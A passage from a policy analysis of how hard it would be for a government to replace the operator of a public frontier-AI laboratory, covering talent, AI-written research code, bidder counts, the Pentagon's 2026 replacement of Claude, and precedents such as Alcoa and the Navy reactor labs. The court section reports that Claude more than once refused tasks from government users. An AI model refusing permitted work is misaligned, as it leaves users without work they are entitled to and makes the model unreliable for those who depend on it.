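Companies that started from nothing took longer. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and its Grok 4 came within a point of the record in July 2025, although xAI has since slipped back. OpenAI's former chief technology officer founded Thinking Machines in early 2025. Its first models in Epoch's data came out in July 2026, and the better one scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 had eleven months earlier. Experienced people can evidently rebuild most of their know-how at a new company, but in these cases it took between one and two years. A government that replaced its operator with a newly formed team should expect a similar delay, unless the team could start from the old operator's software and models.

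Some developers spread know-how on purpose by publishing a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run the model and train it further. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, according to Epoch AI. At the usual rate of progress, an eight-point gain would take nearly seven months, so the size of the lag depends on how it is measured. Mantell and Stewart estimate the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

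These lags understate the problem for an American laboratory. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and an agency would hesitate to base a secure site's work on them. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American open-weight model, was about 17 months behind the leaders in August. Open weights also give a new operator a finished model without the data, software and failed attempts that led to it.

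A company can also copy much of what a rival's model can do without having its weights, by training its own model to imitate the rival model's answers to a very large number of questions. This technique is called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way, and American companies have accused Chinese ones of doing so on a large scale. Distillation doesn't teach the copier how to make a better model, so a new operator at a public laboratory that relied on it could reproduce its predecessor's last model but would have to work out for itself how to improve on it. If the government owned that model outright, the new operator could start from the weights instead.

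### What holds it in

Secrecy protects the details better than the ideas. The leading American companies no longer publish how they train their best models, and a departing employee who took code or data would risk a lawsuit over trade secrets. Rivals can still see what a new model can do as soon as it goes on sale, so they can judge which research is worth copying.

Pay keeps some people in place. jhallard estimates that a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. A company can also grant shares that an employee forfeits by leaving early. But many of the most important researchers are already rich, and jhallard thinks that they care more about the mission, prestige and interesting problems than about another million dollars. Anthropic's founders, for example, left senior jobs at OpenAI because they disagreed with it about safety. People like that could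 leave a government laboratory because they objected to a new operator or to military work, whatever the salary. But a public laboratory with a lot of computing power and unusual problems could keep some of them when its operator changed.

English courts can enforce a reasonable non-compete clause, which matters for Google DeepMind because its headquarters are in London. Courts in many American states also enforce such clauses, but California's generally do not, so a successor could hire an operator's staff more easily at a site in California.

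Some know-how depends on which people work well together. jhallard compares a frontier company to a professional sports team and argues that losing three or four central people in a month would force it to reorganise whole research groups. On this view, a successor that hired half of a team would get much less than half of the team's ability. This is one insider's judgement, but it fits the slow start of well-funded new companies.

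### When the operator's own models do the research

AI models now write much of the code at the leading companies and help to run and analyse experiments. jhallard considers this the most important reason a leader can extend its lead. A better coding model makes the company's programmers faster, so the next model arrives sooner and makes them faster again. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, wrote that evaluators had found that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled. That is a second-hand report in a newsletter, though Epoch's scores for the same months seem to show much the same thing.

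A company can use its best model for months before selling it, or never sell it. Outsiders sometimes see part of what such a model can do. According to Linford, in November 2026 an outside group's research system, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008.

This could make an operator harder to replace than losing its staff would. Suppose a company ran a public laboratory for five years and used its own unreleased models to write the training software and manage the experiments. If the researchers left, the government could offer them more money to come back or look for others with the same skills. But the company would own the models and could withhold them. Researchers who stayed would lose their daily tools, and could be left with a large body of software that no person had written or fully understood. Keeping the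 whole site workforce, which made the handovers at the weapons laboratories so easy, would not solve this.

Staff at xAI used Anthropic's Claude through the coding tool Cursor until Anthropic cut them off, according to press reports that jhallard cites. This is a small precedent for how an outgoing operator could suddenly cut off its successor's access on the day of the handover.

Losing the incumbent's models would hurt some successors more than others. OpenAI would lose little without Anthropic's models because it has comparable ones. A university, a defence contractor or the government itself would have to use commercially available models, and would face the full difference between those and the best unreleased ones. Using AI in research therefore widens the gap between the two or three leading companies and other potential bidders more than it widens the gaps among the leaders.

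Models also can't yet do the whole job. Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, with about as much background as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart reported that none reliably met Epoch's standards, and that they did worst at open-ended work such as designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported that the two newest leading models also fell short of the standard for an employee. So for now people still supply most of the research judgement, and that part of the know-how can stay at the site. But METR found that the relevant abilities are improving rapidly, so this may not last through a five-year contract.

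An agency could measure its dependence during the contract by having one team at the site work for a month with only the models that anyone can buy. It could then compare that team's progress with that of a similar team using the operator's private models.

### What public computing power would change

A private company needs billions of dollars' worth of chips to train a frontier model. It normally gets the money from existing customers and investors, which a newcomer lacks. At a public facility, the government would supply the chips, so a company with good researchers but little capital could bid.

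Whether that would bring in strong bidders depends on what the weaker companies lack. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, and Kimi K2.5 scored only two points lower. It estimates that Grok 4, from xAI, took 86 times as much computation as Kimi K2.5, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower. Epoch labels the GPT-5 and Grok 4 estimates as speculative, and Moonshot benefited from coming later, when more of the methods were known. Even so, skilled researchers can evidently get close to the frontier with relatively little computation, and such a team might do much better with a large public cluster. Meta, by contrast, had plenty of chips in 2025 and was still ten months behind, so more chips would not have helped it much.

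Among American companies, Thinking Machines seems the most likely to become a stronger bidder if given public computing power. Google and OpenAI have huge clusters of their own, so the offer would mean less to them. Free computing power might therefore add weaker bidders to a contest without making the strongest ones more eager to bid.

The chips would also need constant renewal. Worldwide additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If that continued, a purchase equal to a tenth of one year's additions would equal about a thousandth of the additions five years later. A government that bought only one cluster would have little to attract bidders by the first rebid.

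### Who would be left to bid

Eight companies were within about six months of the leader in August. Three were Chinese, and the other five were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta.

Classified work would make it harder to judge which companies could compete. A company would need a security clearance for its facilities, and officials would examine whether foreign owners could influence it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all taken money from Gulf funds. Minority stakes like these do not normally rule a company out, but the government may insist on barriers between the investor and the classified work. Mistral would probably need a separate American subsidiary with its own board, and its models are much further behind.

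Clearances for individuals would probably be the tighter limit. They normally go only to American citizens, and many researchers at American AI companies are foreign, so a company might win the contract because of a team it could not send to the site. jhallard also expects clearances to split a company's workforce and slow communication inside it. An incumbent with staff already cleared would have a head start over any rival, as incumbents at the weapons laboratories presumably do.

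Companies may also refuse to bid, or the government may exclude them. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the terms on which it could use the company's models.

The table below counts the American companies that could plausibly run the laboratory, before any refusals. It uses the October scores for Google and the August ones for the rest.

| How far behind the operator may be | Companies | Rivals if one of them is the incumbent |
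|---|---|---|
| About 3 months | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 2 |
| About 6 months | The same three, with Meta and xAI | 4 |
| About a year | The same five, with Thinking Machines | 5 |
| About a year and a half | The same six, with Nvidia and perhaps others | 6 or more |

How much lag the government could accept depends on what the laboratory is for. jhallard argues that the armed forces often need reliability more than the newest model, but that a small advantage matters a lot in areas such as cyberwarfare. Even there, a model some months old can be useful. In October, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 was 11 points behind the leaders on the cybersecurity version of Epoch's scale. Yet in an experiment by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each.

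Which company is best also depends on the task. In Lee's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering. An agency that knows what it needs might find that its current supplier is not the best choice.

A laboratory that trained models on classified scientific data or studied AI safety could probably tolerate a six-month lag behind the best private models. Four other firms could then replace its operator, which would have to take the threat of a rebid seriously. If the laboratory had to keep up with the best private models, only two firms could replace the operator, and a refusal or a political quarrel could leave the government with one.

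## How hard the US government has found it to change technology suppliers

In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the one company it relied on for advanced AI on its classified networks, over how the armed forces could use Anthropic's model, Claude. It then moved the work to other companies' models in about seven months. This is probably the most direct test so far of whether a government can replace a frontier AI company it depends on.

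### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work that Anthropic supplied through partner companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

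The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it the top-secret clearance it needed for classified work. In February 2026 the military still used OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok only in unclassified settings, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. Claude's lead in classified work therefore came partly from earlier approval, and the Pentagon decided how long rival models would have to wait for theirs.

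Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake, whether or not the Pentagon had a dispute with its maker. He said the sole supplier might have been a company that failed to keep up with the frontier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### A threat that did not work

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how Anthropic's technology could be used, not over price. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons choose targets and fire without a person approving each strike. The Pentagon wanted a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other limits but kept these two.

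Officials disagreed about how easily the Pentagon could replace Claude. In February a senior official told Axios that the military would struggle to do so quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government work. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". He gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats rested on contradictory assumptions about whether the Pentagon could do without Anthropic.

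After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth gave the company six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That put the deadline at 2 September.

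The designation was a much heavier penalty than the loss of a contract. Hegseth also told defence contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, and the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic still refused to drop the limits, telling the California court that doing so would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders started the company.

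Economists who study rebidding usually assume that a supplier weighs profit now against profit later. A company that cares more about something else may ignore the threat of replacement, however many rivals it has. The government can still get the terms it wants by replacing the supplier, as the Pentagon did. OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted the Pentagon's wording, according to the Taiwanese article *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). OpenAI said its contract had "red lines", though critics thought them looser than Anthropic's.

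### What users expected and what happened

In March, Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told Reuters that they were reluctant to give up Claude. One contractor called Claude the best model and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said that staff now sometimes searched large datasets by hand in Excel, which they had previously used Claude to do. Developers were losing Claude Code, which many of them used to write software, and the automated agents they had built to sift through data.

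Most of the expected work in replacing Claude at the Pentagon was retraining staff and rebuilding software. Swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes far longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Palantir's Maven Smart System, used for intelligence analysis and choosing targets, included many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code. A source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the system.

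New software also needs official approval before it can run on military networks. Joe Saunders, who heads the contractor RunSafe Security, thought approval could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

A supplier keeps some of its hold on users while they think it may come back. Some users delayed the change. A Pentagon technologist described colleagues as "slow-rolling" it, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement before the deadline. That hope had some basis, because just after the designation the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic and told it "we are very close here".

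By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, as TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reported from an internal memo. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved, including the Maven work "months ago", and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month.

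The BBC reported on 5 October, about a month after the deadline, that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). Several people told the BBC that the armed forces had used Claude until the beginning of October, including in operations against Iran. A former defence official told the BBC that such tools were not "plug and play" and that removing them would be painful (吳).

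Most of the work took less time than Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months. But that estimate was for approving a new system, and in Maven the Pentagon put new models into a platform it already used.

### A quick switch or a costly one

The switch looks like a success if judged by whether the Pentagon had other suppliers to turn to. Three American companies had comparable models ready, all three accepted the terms Anthropic had refused, and the military moved its most sensitive work to them during a war. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that replacing Claude had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

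Both men had reasons to be positive. Michael was defending his own department's decision. Palantir sells Maven, and Sankar credited the company's commercial growth to the freedom to switch between models. Users may also have preferred ChatGPT partly because they were judging newer versions of it. Every leading company's models improved a good deal during the switch, so a newer Claude might have brought some of the same improvement.

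The evidence that users ended up worse off is no stronger. Most of the complaints to Reuters date from the first weeks, before staff had a good replacement. In September an official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could do work that took four hours on government systems. But this official was complaining about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, which did not let users build agents or connect it to their email. Talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic about putting Claude on GenAI.mil had led to the dispute. The example is therefore better evidence about the platform than about the models that replaced Claude.

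The government's own conduct is a better sign of dependence. In late August, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it was discussing working with Anthropic on the company's new model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas. The Pentagon could find substitutes for Claude in everyday analysis, but parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's newest model six months after the president had told them to stop using its products. A public laboratory that had to match the best private models would probably also be drawn back to a company it had just dismissed.

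None of the officials or users in these accounts measured how much work was lost in the switch. The loss must have been far less than seven months' work, because Claude kept running while staff moved to its replacements. If the available tools had been a fifth less useful for all seven months, the loss would have been about six weeks' work. The Pentagon could have measured the loss by timing analysts on the same tasks before and after the change.

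Claude kept running partly because the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help with the removal. Even if Anthropic had been hostile, it would have found it hard to interfere, because it had no access to the models once the Pentagon had installed them. A public laboratory would lack that protection if its operator kept the models in the operator's own data centres.

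### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two laws to blacklist Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, which reached different results. On 27 August the federal court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had broken the rules for designating a supply-chain risk. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchasing. The two laws set different requirements for banning a supplier (Deutscher 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon's Claude ban*).

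The judges in Washington also gave more weight to the risk of relying on a supplier that limits its product. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down in the middle of a military operation. It noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. The California court examined one such refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem.

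Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to buy its AI elsewhere, so the outcome of Anthropic's lawsuit matters less for lock-in than it might seem. A victory for Anthropic would lift the ban but would not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude again. An agency could replace a laboratory operator at the end of its contract without calling the company a security risk, and so avoid this kind of lawsuit. Losing bidders could still delay the handover with protests, as they did at the Y-12 and Pantex weapons plants.

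### The supplier that stayed

The Pentagon had already changed a major AI supplier once. In 2017 it launched Project Maven to get technology companies' help in finding targets, with Google as the main partner. Google withdrew a year later after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir quickly took over the contract. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) uses the case to illustrate dependence, noting that taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the armed forces.

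After Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon turned to Palantir and then became dependent on it. The Pentagon changed suppliers again in 2026, when it replaced Claude. It could do so fairly quickly, partly because staff used the model through Maven and could switch to another model on the same platform. Removing Palantir would be harder, because Maven also holds the data that the models work on and the tools that turn it into recommendations.

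Toh and Mullins argue that the Pentagon won its fight with Anthropic without reducing its dependence on the technology industry. The Pentagon still rents most of its AI, so it has limited power to inspect or control the models and data behind decisions about the use of force. They trace the problem to the late 1970s, when the government began handing more of its technology development to private firms. After the Cold War the defence industry merged into a few dominant companies, competition faded, and costs did not fall. They want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain important parts of its AI, above all the data systems, while continuing to buy commercial technology. They accept that this would be inefficient and expensive at first.

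They also doubt that the Pentagon has found an adequate replacement for Claude. Their evidence for this is weak, because the reports they cite of the Pentagon's difficulties date from March, before it had done most of the work of replacing Claude. Their larger argument doesn't depend on this point. Having three or four suppliers protects a buyer against any one of them but does little to help a buyer that lacks the staff to judge what they all supply.

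### Why a laboratory would be a harder test

The Pentagon was buying access to models that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already trained for other customers, so it only had to approve and install them and rebuild the software around them. The operator of a public laboratory would be training new models. If the government replaced it, the new operator would have to take over unfinished training runs or start again, and the government could lose work it had already paid for.

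In other ways the Pentagon's job was harder than a laboratory's would be. It had to retrain staff across many offices and contractors while approving new suppliers for secret networks. A laboratory would have one site and far fewer people to retrain.

The Pentagon also had unusually strong backing for the change. The president and the defence secretary had both publicly ordered it, and one official told Reuters that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Most decisions to replace a laboratory operator start with lower-level officials, who would consult the people who work with the incumbent, and in March 2026 many of the people who worked with Claude would have chosen to keep it.

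## What happens to competition when one company runs a public facility

The Pentagon could drop Claude because three other American companies had comparable models. Replacing the next company might be harder if it ran a government laboratory and gained a lead that the others could not overcome. In the United States, companies that ran government facilities have both gained and lost market power. After the Second World War, the government used its aluminium plants to break the monopoly of the company that had run most of them. From the 1940s, it paid two companies to develop reactors for the Navy, and the same two companies later led the market for civilian nuclear power.

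### Alcoa and the wartime aluminium plants

In 1940 the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) had been the only US producer of new aluminium since 1909. Its two basic patents had expired in 1903 and 1906, so something else had kept rivals out. Judge Learned Hand, who ruled against Alcoa in 1945, pointed to its habit of adding capacity ahead of demand, and to its experience, trade connections and skilled staff. Judge Knox, deciding the remedy in 1950, added the shortage of cheap electric power (*United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*). An AI company's lead rests on similar advantages, because the main methods are public but the skill and equipment are not.

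When war orders outran supply in 1941, the government arranged $250 million for new plants that it would own and three companies would run, according to Time's *More Aluminum*. Alcoa got most of the work. That May, it had offered to manage a government smelter for twenty years, provided that the plant's output after the emergency would not hurt private plants. The first contract, signed in August, let Alcoa choose the sites, build the plants with public money and then lease them. A Senate committee under Harry Truman complained that the contract gave the government few safeguards. A new version in December removed Alcoa's right to veto some decisions about ore supplies and output.

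Alcoa built and ran both of the government's main alumina plants, which extract aluminium oxide from ore, and eight of its nine smelters, which turn the oxide into metal. Knox thought the company had done the job well. He found no sign that it had chosen poor sites to weaken future competitors, because government agencies had studied the sites and the supply of electricity had decided most of them.

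A clause in the leases let the government cancel them and take the plants back on 60 days' notice if Alcoa's output averaged less than 40% of capacity for six months. Output fell slightly below that level in the six months to July 1945, as war orders dropped, and the government gave notice on 30 August. Otherwise the leases would have run until late 1947 or 1948. Alcoa turned down a temporary one-year arrangement but left the equipment and materials in place.

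In the Surplus Property Act of 1944, Congress told officials to sell off war plants in ways that discouraged monopoly. Alcoa favoured a plan that would have let it buy or lease several of the best plants. Officials would also have advised the court to find no violation if Alcoa made no more than 75% of the country's aluminium. The Surplus Property Board rejected the plan. It leased the plants to Reynolds Metals, a foil maker that had started smelting in 1941 with a government loan, and to the industrialist Henry Kaiser's company, which was new to the industry. Both companies later bought their plants at what Knox called "give-away" prices. The government knowingly took less money to create a rival, since Alcoa had offered better financial terms for the largest alumina plant than Reynolds eventually gave.

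The table shows who ran the country's capacity for making new aluminium. The 1950 figures are from Knox, and the wartime figures are estimates from his data. The estimates count every government smelter, including some that had already closed.

| Company | 1940 | End of the war | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa | 100% | About 90% | 51% |
| Reynolds | 0% | About 7% | 31% |
| Kaiser | 0% | 0% | 18% |
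| Others | 0% | About 2% | 0% |

Former government plants made up about 38% of the country's aluminum capacity in 1950. If Alcoa had acquired them, it would have had 89%.

Alcoa spent $225 million of its own money expanding its plants during the war, and its capacity to make aluminium sheet more than doubled between 1940 and 1947. It still lost its monopoly, because the government owned the largest part of the new capacity.

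### Alcoa's records and patents

Owning the plants did not give the government everything a new operator needed. According to Stuart Symington, the official in charge of the sales, American Smelting and Refining considered taking over an alumina plant but withdrew after Alcoa refused to show it the operating records. He also accused Alcoa of using its patents to obstruct the lease to Reynolds.

He published those complaints on 6 January 1946. Four days later Alcoa offered a free licence to its patents for making alumina at that plant, and in August extended the offer to Kaiser's plant. It charged for most of its other important patents. Under an October 1948 agreement, a company paid 50 cents a ton to use Alcoa's casting method and a quarter of a cent a pound for its alloys, with lower rates once the industry's output passed a certain level.

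The free licences came with a condition called a grant-back. If Reynolds or Kaiser patented an improvement to the alumina process, Alcoa could use it without paying. Reynolds and Kaiser had no such right to each other's improvements. Knox reasoned that the two small companies had little reason to do research, because their inventions could never put them ahead of Alcoa, their main competitor. In 1949 Alcoa had about half the market but 90% of the researchers, with 762 people in research compared with about 88 at Reynolds and Kaiser combined. Most of that gap must have come from Alcoa's long head start, since the grant-backs were only three years old, but Knox thought the grant-backs would help preserve the gap and declared them unenforceable.

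The new companies also still depended on Alcoa for materials and people. Kaiser bought 92% of its ore from Alcoa between 1946 and 1949. Many of the managers at both companies had trained at Alcoa, because almost nobody else in the country had run an aluminium plant. If a government replaced an AI operator with a newcomer, the newcomer might likewise hire its predecessor's staff and rent its models for years.

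### The antitrust case

The Justice Department had sued Alcoa in 1937. A trial judge ruled for the company, but in March 1945 Hand's court found that it had illegally monopolised aluminium ingot. Hand decided that Alcoa's share of about 90% was enough for a monopoly, doubted that 60% or 64% would be, and said that 33% was certainly not. Excluding rivals by choosing "progressively to embrace each new opportunity as it opened" was enough to break the law, even if Alcoa had not cheated anyone.

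Hand's court left the remedy open until officials had sold the government's plants, because the sales might create enough competition to make a break-up unnecessary. Knox held hearings on that question in 1949 and refused to break up Alcoa. He thought the country needed strong aluminium producers, both for defence and to compete with steel and copper. Alcoa had only one modern alumina plant and one research department, so it would be hard to divide. The sales had also made further competition harder to create, because any new company would have to compete with Reynolds and Kaiser, which had paid very little for their plants.

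Knox instead ordered the main shareholders, who controlled both Alcoa and the Canadian company Aluminium Limited, to sell their shares in one or the other. He kept the case open for five years because Reynolds and Kaiser might falter. The court's oversight lasted until 1957, according to a presentation by the historian George David Smith.

Public ownership was a much faster tool than the lawsuit, which took 13 years to reach a remedy and did not take away any of Alcoa's own plants. The government put rivals into the plants it owned less than a year after the leases ended, even though Alcoa had built those plants and knew them best.

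An AI laboratory would give a government less to hand over than an aluminium smelter, which lasts for decades, because a computing cluster becomes outdated quickly. Even among the wartime smelters, four with half of the government's smelting capacity found no buyer in the industry after the war because their electricity cost too much. To create an AI rival in this way, a government would have to hand over a cluster while it was still modern, together with the models and software, which would matter more than the building.

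### The Navy's reactor laboratories

From the late 1940s the government owned two laboratories that developed reactors for warships. Westinghouse ran one, Bettis, near Pittsburgh, and General Electric ran the other, Knolls, in New York State. Westinghouse's reactor powered the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, which went to sea in 1955. Shippingport, the country's first large civilian nuclear plant, ran on a larger reactor of related design from 1957. By the 1960s Westinghouse and General Electric were the leading sellers of power reactors in the United States.

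Both sold light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and slow the neutrons. Other countries had chosen other designs. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that light water was not an obvious choice, and that in the first years gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate.

Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, used an economic theory about technologies that improve with use to explain why light water reactors became dominant. Makers learn from each sale, so the next unit is cheaper or more reliable and attracts more buyers. A design that gets ahead early can stay ahead even if another would have been better with as much use. Cowan argued that this had happened in nuclear power. Experts considered light water inferior to some alternatives, but the Navy had adopted it early and spent heavily on developing it for submarines. Light water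 had a long head start when utilities began to buy reactors, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready.

The study makes a good case that government orders can decide which technology wins. It cannot prove that light-water reactors would have lost without those orders, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the alternatives had received the same investment. Estimates of how good those alternatives would have become are partly guesses. Light-water reactors also had advantages for submarines, which need compact reactors, and utilities may have preferred a proven design to a theoretically better one.

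We can learn even less from it about whether running the laboratories made Westinghouse and General Electric rich. The two companies already made much of the country's generating equipment and knew the utilities that would buy reactors. The Navy probably chose them partly for the same strengths that later helped them sell civilian plants. The link is especially weak for General Electric. Its naval laboratory, Knolls, started with a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which the Navy soon abandoned. The boiling-water reactor that the company sold to utilities came from a separate programme, so Knolls may have helped General Electric, but not by giving it a finished product.

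An industry can be locked in to a technology without being locked in to one company. Two other American companies, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, sold light-water reactors of the same general type as Westinghouse's, and manufacturers in France, Germany and Japan built them under licence. If a government AI laboratory led the industry to settle on one kind of chip or training method, the operator's rivals could adopt it too, unless the operator owned it.

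### Whether an award would break competition law

The main US merger statute, Section 7 of the Clayton Act, covers purchases of shares or assets that may substantially reduce competition. An ordinary operating contract transfers neither, because the government keeps the site and pays the company a fee to run it. Regulators could probably use the statute if the award came with an exclusive licence to valuable technology, or if two bidders merged their businesses to win it.

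Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the law that Alcoa broke, forbids monopolising a market. Courts today require more than Judge Learned Hand did in the Alcoa case. A company must have monopoly power and have gained or kept it by improper means. While Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stay close to one another, none of them looks like the Alcoa of 1940. Offering the best bid is not improper, and a company may also lobby officials for an award, since courts treat lobbying as a constitutional right.

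Officials have more influence when the government disposes of property. The 1944 act required them to ask the Attorney General whether a sale would conflict with the antitrust laws, and the Justice Department advised in 1945 that any sale to Alcoa would. Federal property law still has a version of that rule, which applies before an agency transfers expensive surplus property, or a patent or process of any value, to a private buyer. If a laboratory planned to sell old chips or exclusive rights in a training method to its operator, the agency might have to consult the Justice Department first.

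The Justice Department's advice doesn't always decide whether a sale goes ahead. In 1948 Jess Larson, who then headed the sales programme, wanted to sell Alcoa a government smelter at Massena, New York, because the military was short of aluminium. The department objected twice. Larson believed the law required him to ask for its opinion but not to follow it, and he accepted Alcoa's offer. Knox later let the sale go ahead. No other company could run the plant, and because local power was limited, the plant would add only about three million pounds to Alcoa's yearly output.

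### What protection a contractor has

Nobody can sue a federal agency under the antitrust laws for choosing one supplier. The Justice Department took that position in its *USPS v. Flamingo* brief, and the Supreme Court ruled for the Postal Service in 2004. A private contractor has less protection from antitrust suits.

The closest precedents come from the early internet, when the National Science Foundation hired Network Solutions to register domain names, making it the only seller of the most popular ones. Customers sued both, claiming that the fees were an unconstitutional tax and that the company had broken antitrust law (Judge Randolph, 1999). The appeals court in Washington ruled for Network Solutions (Wiggin and Dana, *Network Solutions Wins Antitrust Lawsuit Over Domain Name Registration*, 1999).

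In the more revealing case, a would-be competitor, PGMedia, sued Network Solutions for refusing to add new endings for internet addresses, alongside .com and .org, that PGMedia could sell. Judge Patterson ruled for Network Solutions in *PGMedia, Inc. v. Network Solutions, Inc.* (1999). In 2000 the appeals court in New York upheld the ruling because Network Solutions' agreement with the government had required the refusal, but it declined to hold that government contractors are immune in general.

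A company has much less protection from antitrust law when officials tolerate its conduct than when they order it. *Standard Setting by Governmental or Quasi-Governmental Bodies* cites a 1940 Supreme Court decision that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to prop up petrol prices by showing that federal officials had known about it. It also cites a court's 1973 view that the president cannot promise a company immunity from the Sherman Act, even for conduct that his own staff encouraged.

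The Supreme Court has since narrowed contractors' options in a case about the prison company GEO Group. It held that sovereign immunity, the government's protection from being sued, belongs to the government alone. A contractor that loses an early argument for protection must usually wait until the end of the case to appeal. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors* expects more people to sue contractors as a result. The case involved a claim for harm to individuals, so the ruling's effect on antitrust suits is uncertain.

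An AI operator would probably not be liable for keeping other companies off the public chips if its contract required it to. It could be liable if it used its position to make federal customers buy its other products and officials merely allowed it.

### Companies that bid as a team

The Federal Acquisition Regulation allows companies to form teams for federal contracts. Subpart 9.6 recognises that partners with different skills may together offer the government more than any of them could alone, and accepts these teams if the companies fully disclose them. It does not permit teams that would break the antitrust laws. Part 3 requires contracting officers to report suspected collusive bids to the Attorney General.

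An agency would have difficulty telling a useful team from one formed to avoid competition. If a cloud company supplied the data centre and an AI company trained the models, the team would combine different skills. If two of the three leading AI companies bid together, the agency might get a stronger operator but would be left with one strong rival at the rebid. Joint bids easily raise suspicion in a market this small, and GAO has already warned about "competimates" among the nuclear contractors. An agency could ask each team member whether it would have bid alone, and why it chose not to.

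### United Launch Alliance

The US government has openly accepted a monopoly supplier before, in return for conditions. In May 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin announced that they would combine their rocket businesses in a joint venture called United Launch Alliance. They were the only two companies supplying medium and heavy launches to the government, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Intervenes in the Formation of Proposed Joint Venture* (2006). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces merger law alongside the Justice Department, investigated for more than a year.

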